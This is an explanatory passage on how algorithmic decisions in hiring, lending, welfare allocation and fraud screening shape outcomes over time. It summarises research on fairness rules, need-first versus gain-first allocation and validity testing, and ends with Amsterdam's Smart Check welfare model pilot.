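An employer can keep two groups unequal in this way even if neither is less able. Suppose it sets one pass mark for a test that works differently in two equally large groups. In group 1, trained people score between 50 and 100, and untrained people score below 50. In group 2, the dividing line is 70. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The job is worth €10,000, and training costs are spread evenly between zero and €20,000. The employer gains as much from hiring a trained person as it loses from hiring an untrained one.

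| Pass mark | Group 1 members who train | Group 2 members who train | Does the situation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 58 | 42% | 42% | No |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

With a pass mark of 50, 29% of untrained people in group 2 pass, so training is worth only about €7,100 to them. With a pass mark of 70, 40% of trained people in group 1 fail, so training is worth only €6,000 to them. The balanced arrangement in the middle row does not last. If slightly more people in group 1 train one year, the employer earns more by lowering the mark to 50, which encourages still more people in group 1 to train and discourages people in group 2. From then on, group 2 will have fewer qualified applicants, and the employer's data will accurately show this.

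In another version of the model, higher training costs make a group's disadvantage worse. If the gap in costs between the groups is large enough, the only lasting arrangement favours the group with lower costs. Subsidising the disadvantaged group's training can create better arrangements for it, although sometimes at the other group's expense.

In this example, separate pass marks of 50 and 70 would get half of each group to train, because each mark perfectly separates trained from untrained people. But in the 2003 credit data that Liu and colleagues used, the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap. In their simulation, separate rules lowered the share of Black and Hispanic people who invested and raised it for White and Asian people. The differences were below three percentage points, but were much larger under other assumptions about the cost of investing.

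Being accepted can change how hard people try afterwards. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) distinguish a "leg-up" effect, where acceptance brings resources or confidence, from a "lack of motivation" effect, where accepted people make less effort. They analyse two groups that respond differently to decisions, although equally qualified members of each have similar scores. Two fairness rules, demographic parity and equal opportunity, maintain or narrow the long-run gap between the groups if the leg-up effect dominates, but maintain or widen it if lack of motivation does. An employer that doesn't know which effect is stronger among its recruits can't tell in advance whether either rule will help.

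### Leaving a service that works badly

Some people respond to poor treatment by leaving. In a 2018 model by Hashimoto and co-authors, which Liu and colleagues summarise, a service's errors raise the chance that its users leave. A system that minimises its average error serves the smaller group worse, loses more of that group's members and gives the group even less weight the next time. Equal representation can be unstable, so that a small initial difference between groups grows.

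In an invented example, a service has one setting between 0 and 1. The ideal setting is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. Each month, the share of each group that leaves equals the squared distance between the setting and that group's ideal. The setting with the lowest average error equals group 2's share of the users.

The service starts with 600 users from group 1 and 400 from group 2, so it chooses 0.4. That month it loses 16% of group 1 and 36% of group 2. If 120 new people join from each group every month, it has 624 users from group 1 and 376 from group 2 after one month, and about 656 and 350 after two. If it had started with 500 users from each group, the groups would have stayed equal in size.

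Meanwhile, the service's average error falls from 24% to 23%, because the users it serves badly make up a shrinking share of all users. If its owners judge it by current users' satisfaction, they will conclude that it is improving.

Hashimoto and co-authors found that a more cautious training method, which guards against high error in any group, can stabilise equal representation. Their model treats all errors alike, which may suit a voice assistant but not hiring, where a wrongly rejected applicant and a wrongly accepted one have very different reasons to come back. People can also stop using an app much more easily than they can give up a benefit they depend on.

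### Adapting to a rule at unequal cost

Someone who wants a better decision can also try to change the data the system has about them. Sometimes they make a real improvement, such as learning a skill, and sometimes they only improve the data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that models of this behaviour usually start from what people want and how hard each change is for them, whereas performative prediction only assumes that the population responds smoothly to the model.

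When gaming a decision system is easier for richer people, measures to prevent it can shut out qualified poorer people. Suppose qualified students score 600 on an entrance test and unqualified ones score 500, whatever their background. A university that admits everyone above 550 makes no mistakes. Then richer families pay for coaching that adds 100 points without making anyone better prepared. The unqualified rich students now score 600 and get in. If the university raises its cut-off to 650 to stop them, it again sorts the rich students correctly, but it rejects every qualified student who could not afford coaching.

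Hu and co-authors and, separately, Milli and co-authors studied this kind of unequal burden in 2019. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Hu and co-authors found that subsidising the disadvantaged group's attempts to game the system can do harm. The training subsidies above, by contrast, pay for a real improvement in people's qualifications.

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, propose a way to measure unequal effort. They compare a person's present position with the target position in the ranking of that person's own group:

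effort = max(0, rank of the new value − rank of the old value)

If a better decision requires a score that 30% of one group reach but only 5% of another, a person in the middle of the first group has to climb 20 percentage points in their group's ranking, and a person in the middle of the second has to climb 45. The measure assumes that a value is hard to reach if few people in the group have reached it. That is reasonable for school grades in a poor district, but less so for something that people in the group have not wanted.

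Heidari and colleagues also simulate people who copy someone the system has rewarded if the benefit exceeds the effort. Using data on students' performance, they find that different prediction models shift the groups' qualifications in different directions. A school that chose between those models on accuracy alone would also unknowingly influence how its pupils try to change.

### Real data, simulated people

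All these papers use mathematics and simulation to study the most important part, how people change after a decision. Perdomo and colleagues start from a real dataset but model how people respond to the lender. Heidari and colleagues do the same with the student data. Zhang and colleagues use loan and reoffending records that each describe a single point in time, and make assumptions about later behaviour.

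The lending simulations are also not fully independent, because both papers by Liu and colleagues, the one by Zhang and colleagues and the one from November 2026 use the same US credit scores from 2003. Those data show how often people with a given score later fell behind on a debt, but not what would have happened to the same people under a different decision, so the 75 points gained for a repayment and the 150 lost for a default are assumptions. The table from Valdrighi and colleagues shows that doubling the gain for a repayment changes how much weight a lender should give to fairness.

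Some parts of the models have better support. Liu and colleagues (2019) cite extensive economic research on giving disadvantaged people better opportunities, including a well-known study of children whose families moved to better neighbourhoods. This research suggests that investing in people can improve their outcomes, but it doesn't test whether an employer's algorithm discourages them from training. Liu and colleagues also say that testing their model on a real application would require data from randomised trials.

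A lender could run a small version of such a trial by approving a random half of the applicants just below its threshold and following both halves for several years. It would learn whether the loans raised or lowered borrowers' scores, and whether the people it refused applied again. The trial would have to exclude anyone whom a loan seemed likely to harm, so the lender could learn about applicants at 75% but not about those at 40%.

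## Choosing the largest immediate gain over many years

A training place, a rent subsidy or a loan can change a person's prospects for years. An agency that helps whoever gains most this year doesn't count those later changes. Even if it measures welfare perfectly and counts everyone equally, it can end up with less total welfare than an agency that accepts smaller gains at first. The liver score's five-year limit similarly left out the benefit of each transplant beyond five years. An agency that chooses again every year has a further problem, because this year's choice affects how much people stand to gain or lose next year.

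Homelessness services face this choice. According to *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a paper on caseworkers' decisions, the services' rule is to help the most vulnerable household first, but evaluators often judge them by how many households stay housed, which favours those with more to gain. In China, officials seem to allocate the minimum-income benefit, Dibao, by need. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, studied 3,102 households, 265 of which began receiving it between 2017 and 2019. Low income explained who got the benefit much better than predicted gains in spending on food and education did. This finding doesn't show whether allocating by need made people better off in the long run.

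### Two people and one unit of help

Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, compare the two rules mathematically. In their model, N people each have a welfare level U, such as their income, and an agency can help M of them in each period. A person's level changes on average by

a · f(U) − (1 − a) · g(U)

where a is 1 if the agency helps and 0 if it doesn't. The person gains f with help and loses g without it, for example through illness or the loss of a job. The immediate effect of helping someone is f + g, because help brings the gain and also prevents the loss.

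Wu and colleagues assume that people who are better off gain more from help and lose less without it. Sociologists call this pattern of advantage building on itself the Matthew effect. A gain-first agency helps the M people with the largest f + g, and a need-first agency helps the M people with the lowest levels. Wu and colleagues call the first rule utilitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. "Utilitarian" is a little misleading, because someone who wanted the highest total over many years would not necessarily choose the largest gain today.

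Suppose an agency can help one of two people each year. Someone doing badly (a level below 20) gains 3 with help and loses 1 without it. Someone doing well gains 4 with help and loses 0.5 without it. Ines starts at 30 and Jonas at 10. Helping Ines changes the total by 4 − 1 = 3, and helping Jonas changes it by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

| | Gain first: Ines / Jonas | Total | Need first: Ines / Jonas | Total |
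|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 / 10 | 40 | 30 / 10 | 40 |
| After 1 year | 34 / 9 | 43 | 29.5 / 13 | 42.5 |
| After 4 years | 46 / 6 | 52 | 28 / 22 | 50 |
| After 8 years | 62 / 2 | 64 | 30.5 / 33.5 | 64 |
| After 20 years | 110 / −10 | 100 | 51.5 / 54.5 | 106 |

The need-first agency falls behind for four years. By then both people are doing well, so each year one gains 4 and the other loses only 0.5, and the total rises by 3.5. The gain-first agency's total still rises by only 3 a year, because Jonas never recovers. The totals are equal after eight years, and the need-first agency is ahead from the ninth. If the levels from every year are added up, instead of comparing only the latest ones, the need-first agency doesn't move ahead until the fourteenth.

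Anyone evaluating the rules after three or four years would therefore choose the wrong one for the long run, even with perfect data. The gain-first agency would also see no reason to switch rules later, because helping Ines has an immediate effect of 4.5 every year, compared with 4 for helping Jonas.

### When helping the neediest raises the total

Write f⁺ and f⁻ for the highest and lowest values of f, and g⁺ and g⁻ for those of g. Wu and colleagues assume that these limits are the same for everyone. Their survival condition is then

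M · f⁻ > (N − M) · g⁺

If people take turns, each person gets help once every N ÷ M periods. The condition is that one round of help adds more than a person loses while waiting for the next, even if help always brings the smallest gain and waiting the largest loss. The condition holds for Ines and Jonas because 3 is greater than 1.

The main theorem says that if the survival condition and the Matthew effect both hold, the need-first rule produces long-run average growth at least as high as the gain-first rule, with probability 1. It also needs some technical conditions, such as a limit on the size of random shocks. The growth rates per person are

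need first: (M ÷ N) · f⁺ − ((N − M) ÷ N) · g⁻

gain first: (M ÷ N) · f⁺ − ((N − M) ÷ N) · g⁺

For Ines and Jonas, these come to 1.75 and 1.5, or 3.5 and 3 for the pair. Both rules eventually get the highest possible return on the help they give. They differ only in how much people lose when they go without help, which is g⁻ under one rule and g⁺ under the other.

The first half of the proof shows that, under the survival condition, the total rises on average in every period whoever gets the help, because M people gain at least f⁻ each and the rest lose at most g⁺ each. The need-first rule also keeps people close together, since anyone who falls behind is helped next. So everyone rises with the total and ends up where people gain the most from help and lose the least without it.

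Under the gain-first rule, a person who gets help tends to rise, which makes her a stronger candidate next time, while the others tend to fall. A recipient can still lose her place through bad luck. To bound the chance of this, Wu and colleagues adapt Lundberg's inequality from insurance mathematics, under which an insurer's chance of ever going bankrupt shrinks exponentially as its reserves grow. Each new group of recipients therefore has at least some fixed chance p of keeping its place for ever. The chance that the group changes m times is then at most about (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows, so eventually the same M people get all the help.

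Choosing people at random achieves the same long-run growth as the need-first rule, though it took longer to do so in the simulations. The advantage therefore comes from spreading help around, and an agency that can't measure need could get much of that advantage by choosing at random.

The result also depends heavily on how g changes with welfare. If everyone loses the same amount without help, the two rules tie. If people who are better off lose more, the gain-first rule does better. For example, if we swap the losses in the Ines and Jonas case, so that someone doing well loses 1 and someone doing badly loses 0.5, the need-first rule eventually adds 3 a year and the gain-first rule adds 3.5.

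Wu and colleagues prove much less for the case where help does the most for people in the middle, which is what Austria's employment service assumed about jobseekers. They show only that the need-first rule has some chance, possibly a small one, of doing at least as well.

### When there is too little help

The opposite of the survival condition is the ruin condition:

M · f⁺ < (N − M) · g⁻

Here the help is too small to offset even the mildest losses, so no rule can protect everyone from decline. The gain-first rule produces at least as high a total as the need-first rule because it keeps a few people in the range where help adds the most, while the need-first rule lets everyone fall to the range where help adds the least.

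The table uses the gains and losses from the example but divides one unit of help a year among more people. It shows the long-run change in the total, leaving out the effects of chance.

| People | Condition | Need first | Gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Survival | +3 a year | +2 a year |
| 6 | Neither | +1.5 if all start well off, −2 if all start badly off | −1 a year |
| 10 | Ruin | −6 a year | −5 a year |

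With ten people, the gain-first rule raises one person by 4 a year while the other nine each fall by 1, for a total loss of 5. Under the need-first rule, all ten fall by 0.6 a year, for a total loss of 6. An agency that gives priority to the worst-off would still prefer the need-first rule.

Wu and colleagues leave cases between the two conditions to later research. In the example, these are groups of four to nine people. With six people, the need-first rule can keep a prosperous group prosperous but can't rescue a poor one. A recession that pushed all six below 20 could therefore change which rule produces the higher total, even if the agency's budget stayed the same.

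### A simulation with American incomes

To see how long the reversal takes, Wu and colleagues ran the model with starting incomes from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US Census Bureau survey. They grouped the 39,720 people in their sample into 206 units of about 200 each, and the agency helped one unit per step. The gain-first rules did better initially, but the need-first rules overtook them after a few hundred steps. When the researchers set the gains and losses to meet the ruin condition instead, the gain-first rules came out ahead.

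Only the starting incomes come from the survey. The researchers generated f and g, so the simulation does not test whether American households gain and lose in this way. With 206 units and help for only one at a time, the survival condition holds only if a single round of help adds more than 205 times the largest loss a unit can suffer in a step. Few real programmes have that large an effect, though most reach more than one in 206 people at a time.

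The steps have no fixed length either. If each were a month, 300 steps would take 25 years, far longer than any government's term. But helping every unit once takes 206 steps, so an agency that helped a larger share at each step would probably see the reversal sooner.

The simulations also relaxed the assumption that the limits on gains and losses are the same for everyone. The need-first rule still usually did better in the long run if people did not differ too much, and its advantage grew when the poorest could lose more. If some people can gain far more from help than others ever could, the gain-first rule may be better even over a long period.

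### Lenders that look further ahead

Two papers from 2026 ask a similar question about lenders, who want profit and not only welfare. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, start from the lending model in which a repayment raises a borrower's score and a default lowers it. They call a policy fair if it leaves the average scores of two groups no more than a set amount apart. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the lender gives up in the worst case:

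price of fairness = 1 − (highest profit under a fair policy ÷ highest profit)

Over a single round, a rule that forbids any widening of the gap between two groups can reduce a lender's profit by close to 100%, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are the same except that the first includes ten good borrowers, the only ones in either group. Lending to them would raise the first group's average and widen the gap, so the lender can't serve its only profitable customers.

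Jabbari and Wang propose that, over many rounds, the lender approve everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people on whom it expects to lose money at first. If the lender gains 1 on a repayment and loses 4 on a default, one such person would be an applicant who has a 75% chance of repaying and whose chance rises by an average of 5 points with each loan.

| Loan | Chance of repayment | Expected profit | Running total |
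|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2nd | 80% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3rd | 85% | +0.25 | 0 |
| 4th | 90% | +0.50 | +0.50 |

A lender that plans only two loans ahead refuses her, but one that plans four ahead accepts her. Jabbari and Wang prove that under certain conditions the price of fairness falls to zero or nearly zero as the number of rounds grows. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more in total than a lender that maximised each round's profit.

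The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. One version requires the people the lender selects to have only a tiny chance of defaulting. The other assumes that a loan improves every applicant's score on average, which excludes the borrowers who cause most of the harm in other lending models. The theorem also assumes that the lender survives its early losses and can lend to as many people as it likes.

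*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Its simulated lender learns by trial and error from 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting characteristics come from a dataset on US incomes. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or if its past applications succeeded. The table shows the average outcome over ten runs for each of four objectives when the lender takes this behaviour into account.

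| What the lender aims for | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap between men and women | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equal approval rates for creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit and the wealth of the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

Equal approval rates barely narrowed the wealth gap. The lender met that target early and then behaved almost as if it had aimed for profit alone. Men started out wealthier, applied more and ended up with four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, which approval rates don't measure. Including the wealth gap in the objective worked much better, because the lender could not meet that target while the gap was still growing.

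In the last row, men's wealth grew only a tenth as much as women's, so the lender seems to have overshot and left men behind. This may have more to do with how the lender was trained than with the principle of putting the worst-off first. Wu and colleagues' need-first rule can't overshoot for long, because it selects the worst-off person again in every period. Palit and colleagues' lender instead had to learn a policy from experience, and they suggest that an objective that depends on only one group's wealth gave it too little to learn from.

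All three papers find that early results can be a poor guide to later ones, but their models differ in ways that affect the conclusions.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jabbari and Wang | Palit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure of success | Average growth in welfare | Lender's profit | Lender's profit and the wealth gap |
| Effect of going without | Welfare falls | None | None on wealth, but the group applies less |
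| Limit on how many people get help | Yes | No | No |
| Long-run cost of the fairer policy | None, if the survival condition holds | Little or none | About a third of profit |

In both lending models, a refusal leaves a person's score or wealth unchanged. Neither model therefore includes the process on which Wu and colleagues' theorem depends, in which people without help keep losing ground. In the lending models, the benefits of taking a longer view come from gains that a refusal would have prevented.

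The two lending papers also differ on whether a lender eventually recovers the cost of fairness. In Jabbari and Wang's model, borrowers who repay become safer customers, so the lender can recover its early losses. Palit and colleagues keep each person's risk of default fixed in their experiments. Lending to a risky applicant may make her richer but never makes her more likely to repay, so the lender bears the cost for as long as it lends to her. Whether a lender recovers its losses in practice depends on which assumption is closer to the truth for its borrowers.

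### What an agency would need to know

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agency could estimate f and g from small pilots or from surveys that follow people for years, then use the estimates to check the two conditions. If the agency can help 200 of 1,000 families each year, the survival condition requires the smallest gain from help to be more than four times the largest loss without it. If help adds at least €1,200 to a family's yearly income, the condition holds as long as no family loses €300 or more in a year without help. If the largest loss were estimated at €250 with a margin of error of €100, the agency could not tell whether the condition holds, because the true loss could be above €300.

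Whether the agency meets the condition also depends on its budget. If the largest loss were €350, the agency would meet the condition with 226 places but not with 200.

An ordinary trial wouldn't provide these numbers directly. It measures the difference between people who got help and people who didn't, which is f + g. A difference of €1,450 could be a gain of €1,200 and a loss of €250, which meets the condition, or a gain of €900 and a loss of €550, which does not. The agency has to track how each group changes from its own starting point, separately for poorer and better-off families. It also has to keep following families it turned away, which many agencies have no reason to do. The conditions use the most extreme gains and losses rather than the averages, and these extremes are hard to estimate from a small pilot.

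There is some evidence that poorer people gain less from help. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues analysed a cash-transfer programme in Kenya with 4,749 eligible households. They used a model to predict which half would be poorest without the money and which half would benefit most from it. Consumption rose 64% more in the half predicted to benefit most than in the half predicted to be poorest. In the 2025 version, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing people only by poverty is unattractive unless the planner has an extreme preference for redistribution.

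This is a serious argument against the need-first rule. But their calculation covers a limited period, on the grounds that programmes usually choose recipients again every few years, so it can't show whether the ranking would later reverse, as it does for Ines and Jonas.

Evidence from Bangladesh supports one part of Wu and colleagues' model and contradicts another. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,000 very poor households for 11 years. A random half received a large asset, usually a cow, in 2007. Households whose total assets after the transfer exceeded about $504, adjusted for local prices, built up more, while those below that level tended to slide back.

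The decline fits the idea that people at the bottom lose ground. But households above the threshold kept rising without further transfers, whereas in the model everyone without help declines. If such a threshold exists, giving everyone a little help may achieve little, and it may be better to give each household a single transfer large enough to cross it. An agency with little money might then start with households just below the threshold, which are neither the poorest nor the richest. Balboni and colleagues cite several studies elsewhere that found no such threshold, so an agency can't assume that its clients face one.

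An agency can't tell which condition it is in from poverty statistics alone. *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't* (Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues, 2026) used twenty years of household data from 27 European countries to estimate how long people take to escape poverty. This time differed by a factor of up to four between countries with nearly the same poverty rate. In simulations based on the same kind of data, people in poor health were less likely to keep an increase in income for five years, and the difference was larger for bigger increases. An agency that recorded only income would miss this and might overestimate what a cash payment does for someone who is ill.

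The answer can also change over time. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) offers a method for finding a policy that leads a population to a chosen long-run state, but the method assumes that people's responses to decisions stay the same. In the Netherlands, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the expected time to escape from the lowest level of welfare rose from 3.2 years before the pandemic to 3.6 years during it. Across the 27 countries, escaping became harder mainly for people who were already poor and in bad health. An agency that had estimated its gains and losses in 2019 would have had to measure them again a year later.

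## Testing whether a deployed system serves its stated goal

Most checks on a decision system compare its predictions with the label its developers trained it to predict. If that label is a poor substitute for the system's stated goal, repeating the check won't reveal the problem.

### What an accuracy test leaves out

An accuracy test estimates

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where f(X) is the system's prediction, Y is the label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The outcome the institution cares about, usually written Y*, does not appear in the formula.

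Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of St George's Medical School, whose admissions program learned, from earlier decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. Suppose the earlier selectors had wrongly rejected 10 women in every 100 applicants. Measured against their decisions, a program that copied them exactly would be 100% accurate. A program that also admitted those 10 women would be 90% accurate, so the worse program would score higher.

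### Checking the score against several outcomes

An evaluator can list several outcomes the goal implies and compare the system's scores with each one, group by group. Auditors did this when they compared an American health-care algorithm's cost-based scores with patients' illnesses.

Suppose a score predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work within three months. Among people with a score of 60%, 60% of the men and 60% of the women find work in that time. Two years later, 55% of the men with that score are in work, but only 40% of the women. The score accurately predicted three-month employment for both groups, but an agency that wants people to have lasting jobs would overestimate the women's prospects if it relied on the score. Evaluators should choose which outcomes to measure in advance, because anyone who tries enough outcomes will find one that makes the system look good or bad.

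The results can also be hard to interpret. Coston trained a simple model on American law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The table shows how well the model's score separates students on five characteristics, measured by AUC.

| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 0.63 |
| Overall law school grades | 0.65 |
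| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Being White | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 (chance) |

By one measure, the model is better at identifying White students than at predicting any kind of academic success. But by average squared error, another common measure, it predicts both kinds of grades slightly better than race. An evaluator could therefore defend either conclusion by choosing the measure.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

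Coston proposes a formal test to settle such cases. The evaluator names one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. Some correlation between the two kinds of outcome is acceptable. The evaluator then checks whether the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones.

1. On one part of the data, the evaluator converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome.
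2. On another part, the evaluator calculates the penalty for each person and each outcome.
3. For each person, the evaluator ranks the outcomes from the smallest penalty to the largest.
4. The evaluator compares the impermissible outcome's average rank with what random shuffling would produce. With three permissible outcomes, that is 2.5.

A system passes if the impermissible outcome ranks clearly worse than chance. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. Coston advises evaluators to reconsider what they are predicting if the system keeps failing on plenty of data, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

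The law school model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed.

The result for race has a problem, though. In these data, 93% of students are White, while about half have first-year grades above the median. After step 1, a score made of random numbers would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The logarithmic penalty for a White student would then be −ln 0.93 (about 0.07) for race and −ln 0.5 (about 0.69) for grades. Race would look better predicted than first-year grades for 93% of students, although the score contained no information about either.

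Coston intends step 1 to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't remove this distortion. Evaluators could correct for it by dividing each outcome's average penalty by the penalty for giving everyone the average probability. The AUC of 0.89 doesn't depend on how many students are White, so it is better evidence against the first model, and the case against the second model is weaker.

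The same doubt affects Coston's other example, COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The test could not establish that COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict being under 25. The AUCs are 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age. The same comparison with race narrowly missed the passing threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 when 0.025 or less was required. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and so had no chance to reoffend.

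A system could pass the test and still have the wrong objective. The health-care algorithm predicted cost well and might have passed with race as the impermissible outcome, even though cost was the wrong label.

### Working out whose gains count

The tests so far concern predictions. Another approach is to work out which welfare weights would explain a system's decisions. If an agency gives equal priority to a family that would gain 15 from a programme and one that would gain 10, it is acting as if each unit of gain to the first family counts only two-thirds as much as a unit of gain to the second.

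*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) applied this idea to PROGRESA, a programme Mexico launched in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they went to the doctor, sent their children to school, or both. A poverty score ranked the households within each poor community.

They write the value of helping household i as

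μ(xᵢ) × (Δcᵢ + λ₁Δsᵢ + λ₂Δhᵢ + C)

Here Δc, Δs and Δh are the programme's effects on consumption (in logarithms), schooling and child health. λ₁ and λ₂ are the values of schooling and health relative to consumption, and C is the value of paying a household regardless of these effects. The welfare weight μ can depend on characteristics x, such as income and whether the household head is indigenous.

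The estimates of the programme's effects came from an experiment in which the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. A machine learning method called a causal forest compared the two groups to estimate how much each kind of household gained. The next step was to find the weights that best reproduced the programme's actual ranking of 6,642 households with young and school-age children.

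The score ranked indigenous households 47% higher than others, but these households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for that, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households, with a margin of error from about 4% to 19%. The implied weight also fell by 0.14% for each 1% of extra income and rose by 5.7% for each extra person in the household.

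Giving every household the same weight would have moved indigenous households much further up the list, while poorer and larger households would have lost some priority. The model predicts that average consumption would have been about 2% higher, but that young children would have had slightly more sick days. A planner who wanted to correct only the weight given to indigenous households would have to change it separately.

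The ranking also seems to have placed little value on children's health. It is consistent with valuing a prevented sick day at no more than 2% of a day's consumption per person, whereas Mexicans surveyed in 2021 valued one at 34%. Both estimates are rough.

This doesn't prove that officials cared less about indigenous families. They designed the score before the experiment had measured who gained, so they may have expected these families to gain less than they did. The result also depends on which outcomes are included, since the method gives no value to any outcome left out. It depends too on measuring consumption in logarithms. In pesos, a poor household's gain would look smaller, so a higher weight would be needed to explain its place in the ranking.

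The method requires data that few agencies have, from an experiment that included both the people the policy would select and the people it would turn away. Where such data exist, an agency could calculate the weights implied by a score before adopting it and compare them with the weights it is willing to defend in public.

### Why a test before launch can mislead

A test before launch has to use past cases, which may differ from the cases the system will face. In an invented example, a model flags 70% of the applications that have a problem and 30% of those that don't. Its developers test it on past investigations, half of which found a problem, so 70% of its flags in the test are correct. Only 7% of new applications have a problem, so after launch about 15% of its flags are correct.

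| Per 1,000 applications | Past investigations | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a problem | 500 | 70 |
| Problems the model flags | 350 | 49 |
| Sound applications it wrongly flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 15% |

The model treats each kind of application exactly as it did in the test, but most of its flags are now wrong.

A system can drift further from its stated goal after launch. If a model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, a housing shortage will raise the risk scores of honest people who have to keep moving. Staff may also become stricter about what counts as a problem, which changes what the label means.

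A correction for bias can go out of date. Suppose a model overstates one group's risk by 5 percentage points, and its developers deduct 5 points to compensate. If the overstatement later shrinks to 1 point, the correction leaves the group's estimated risk 4 points too low, and the model starts to favour that group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing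 debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual characteristics. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

Each application in the training data was labelled as "investigation worthy" or not. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who obtained the model and had the city run tests for them report that officials admitted this judgement was subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

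The city also had to choose a definition of bias. These are the original model's results by nationality, where "sound" means an application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged applicants whose applications were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
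| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants on the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the third measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice rules out equality on the fourth measure, because the third equals the fourth multiplied by the share of applications that are sound, which differs between the groups. It is about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for others. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Labelling an application as sound is subjective, so part of the difference between the groups' shares may come from the people who did the labelling.

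The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

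The developers then reweighted the training data. Past cases that needed investigating counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. For sound cases, they did the reverse. This removed nearly all of the nationality gap on past applications, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, but the city did not check for this. In *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, officials wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

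### What happened in live use

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

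Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. Training on data in which half the cases had problems would probably have this effect. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. An outdated correction could produce a reversal by nationality, but the developers had not tried to correct the gap between men and women.

Chance may have contributed to this gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. Detecting a real difference of that size four times out of five would take about 3,200 people in each group.

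Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added very roughly the number of applications this calculation requires. But the applicants would have faced real investigations. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

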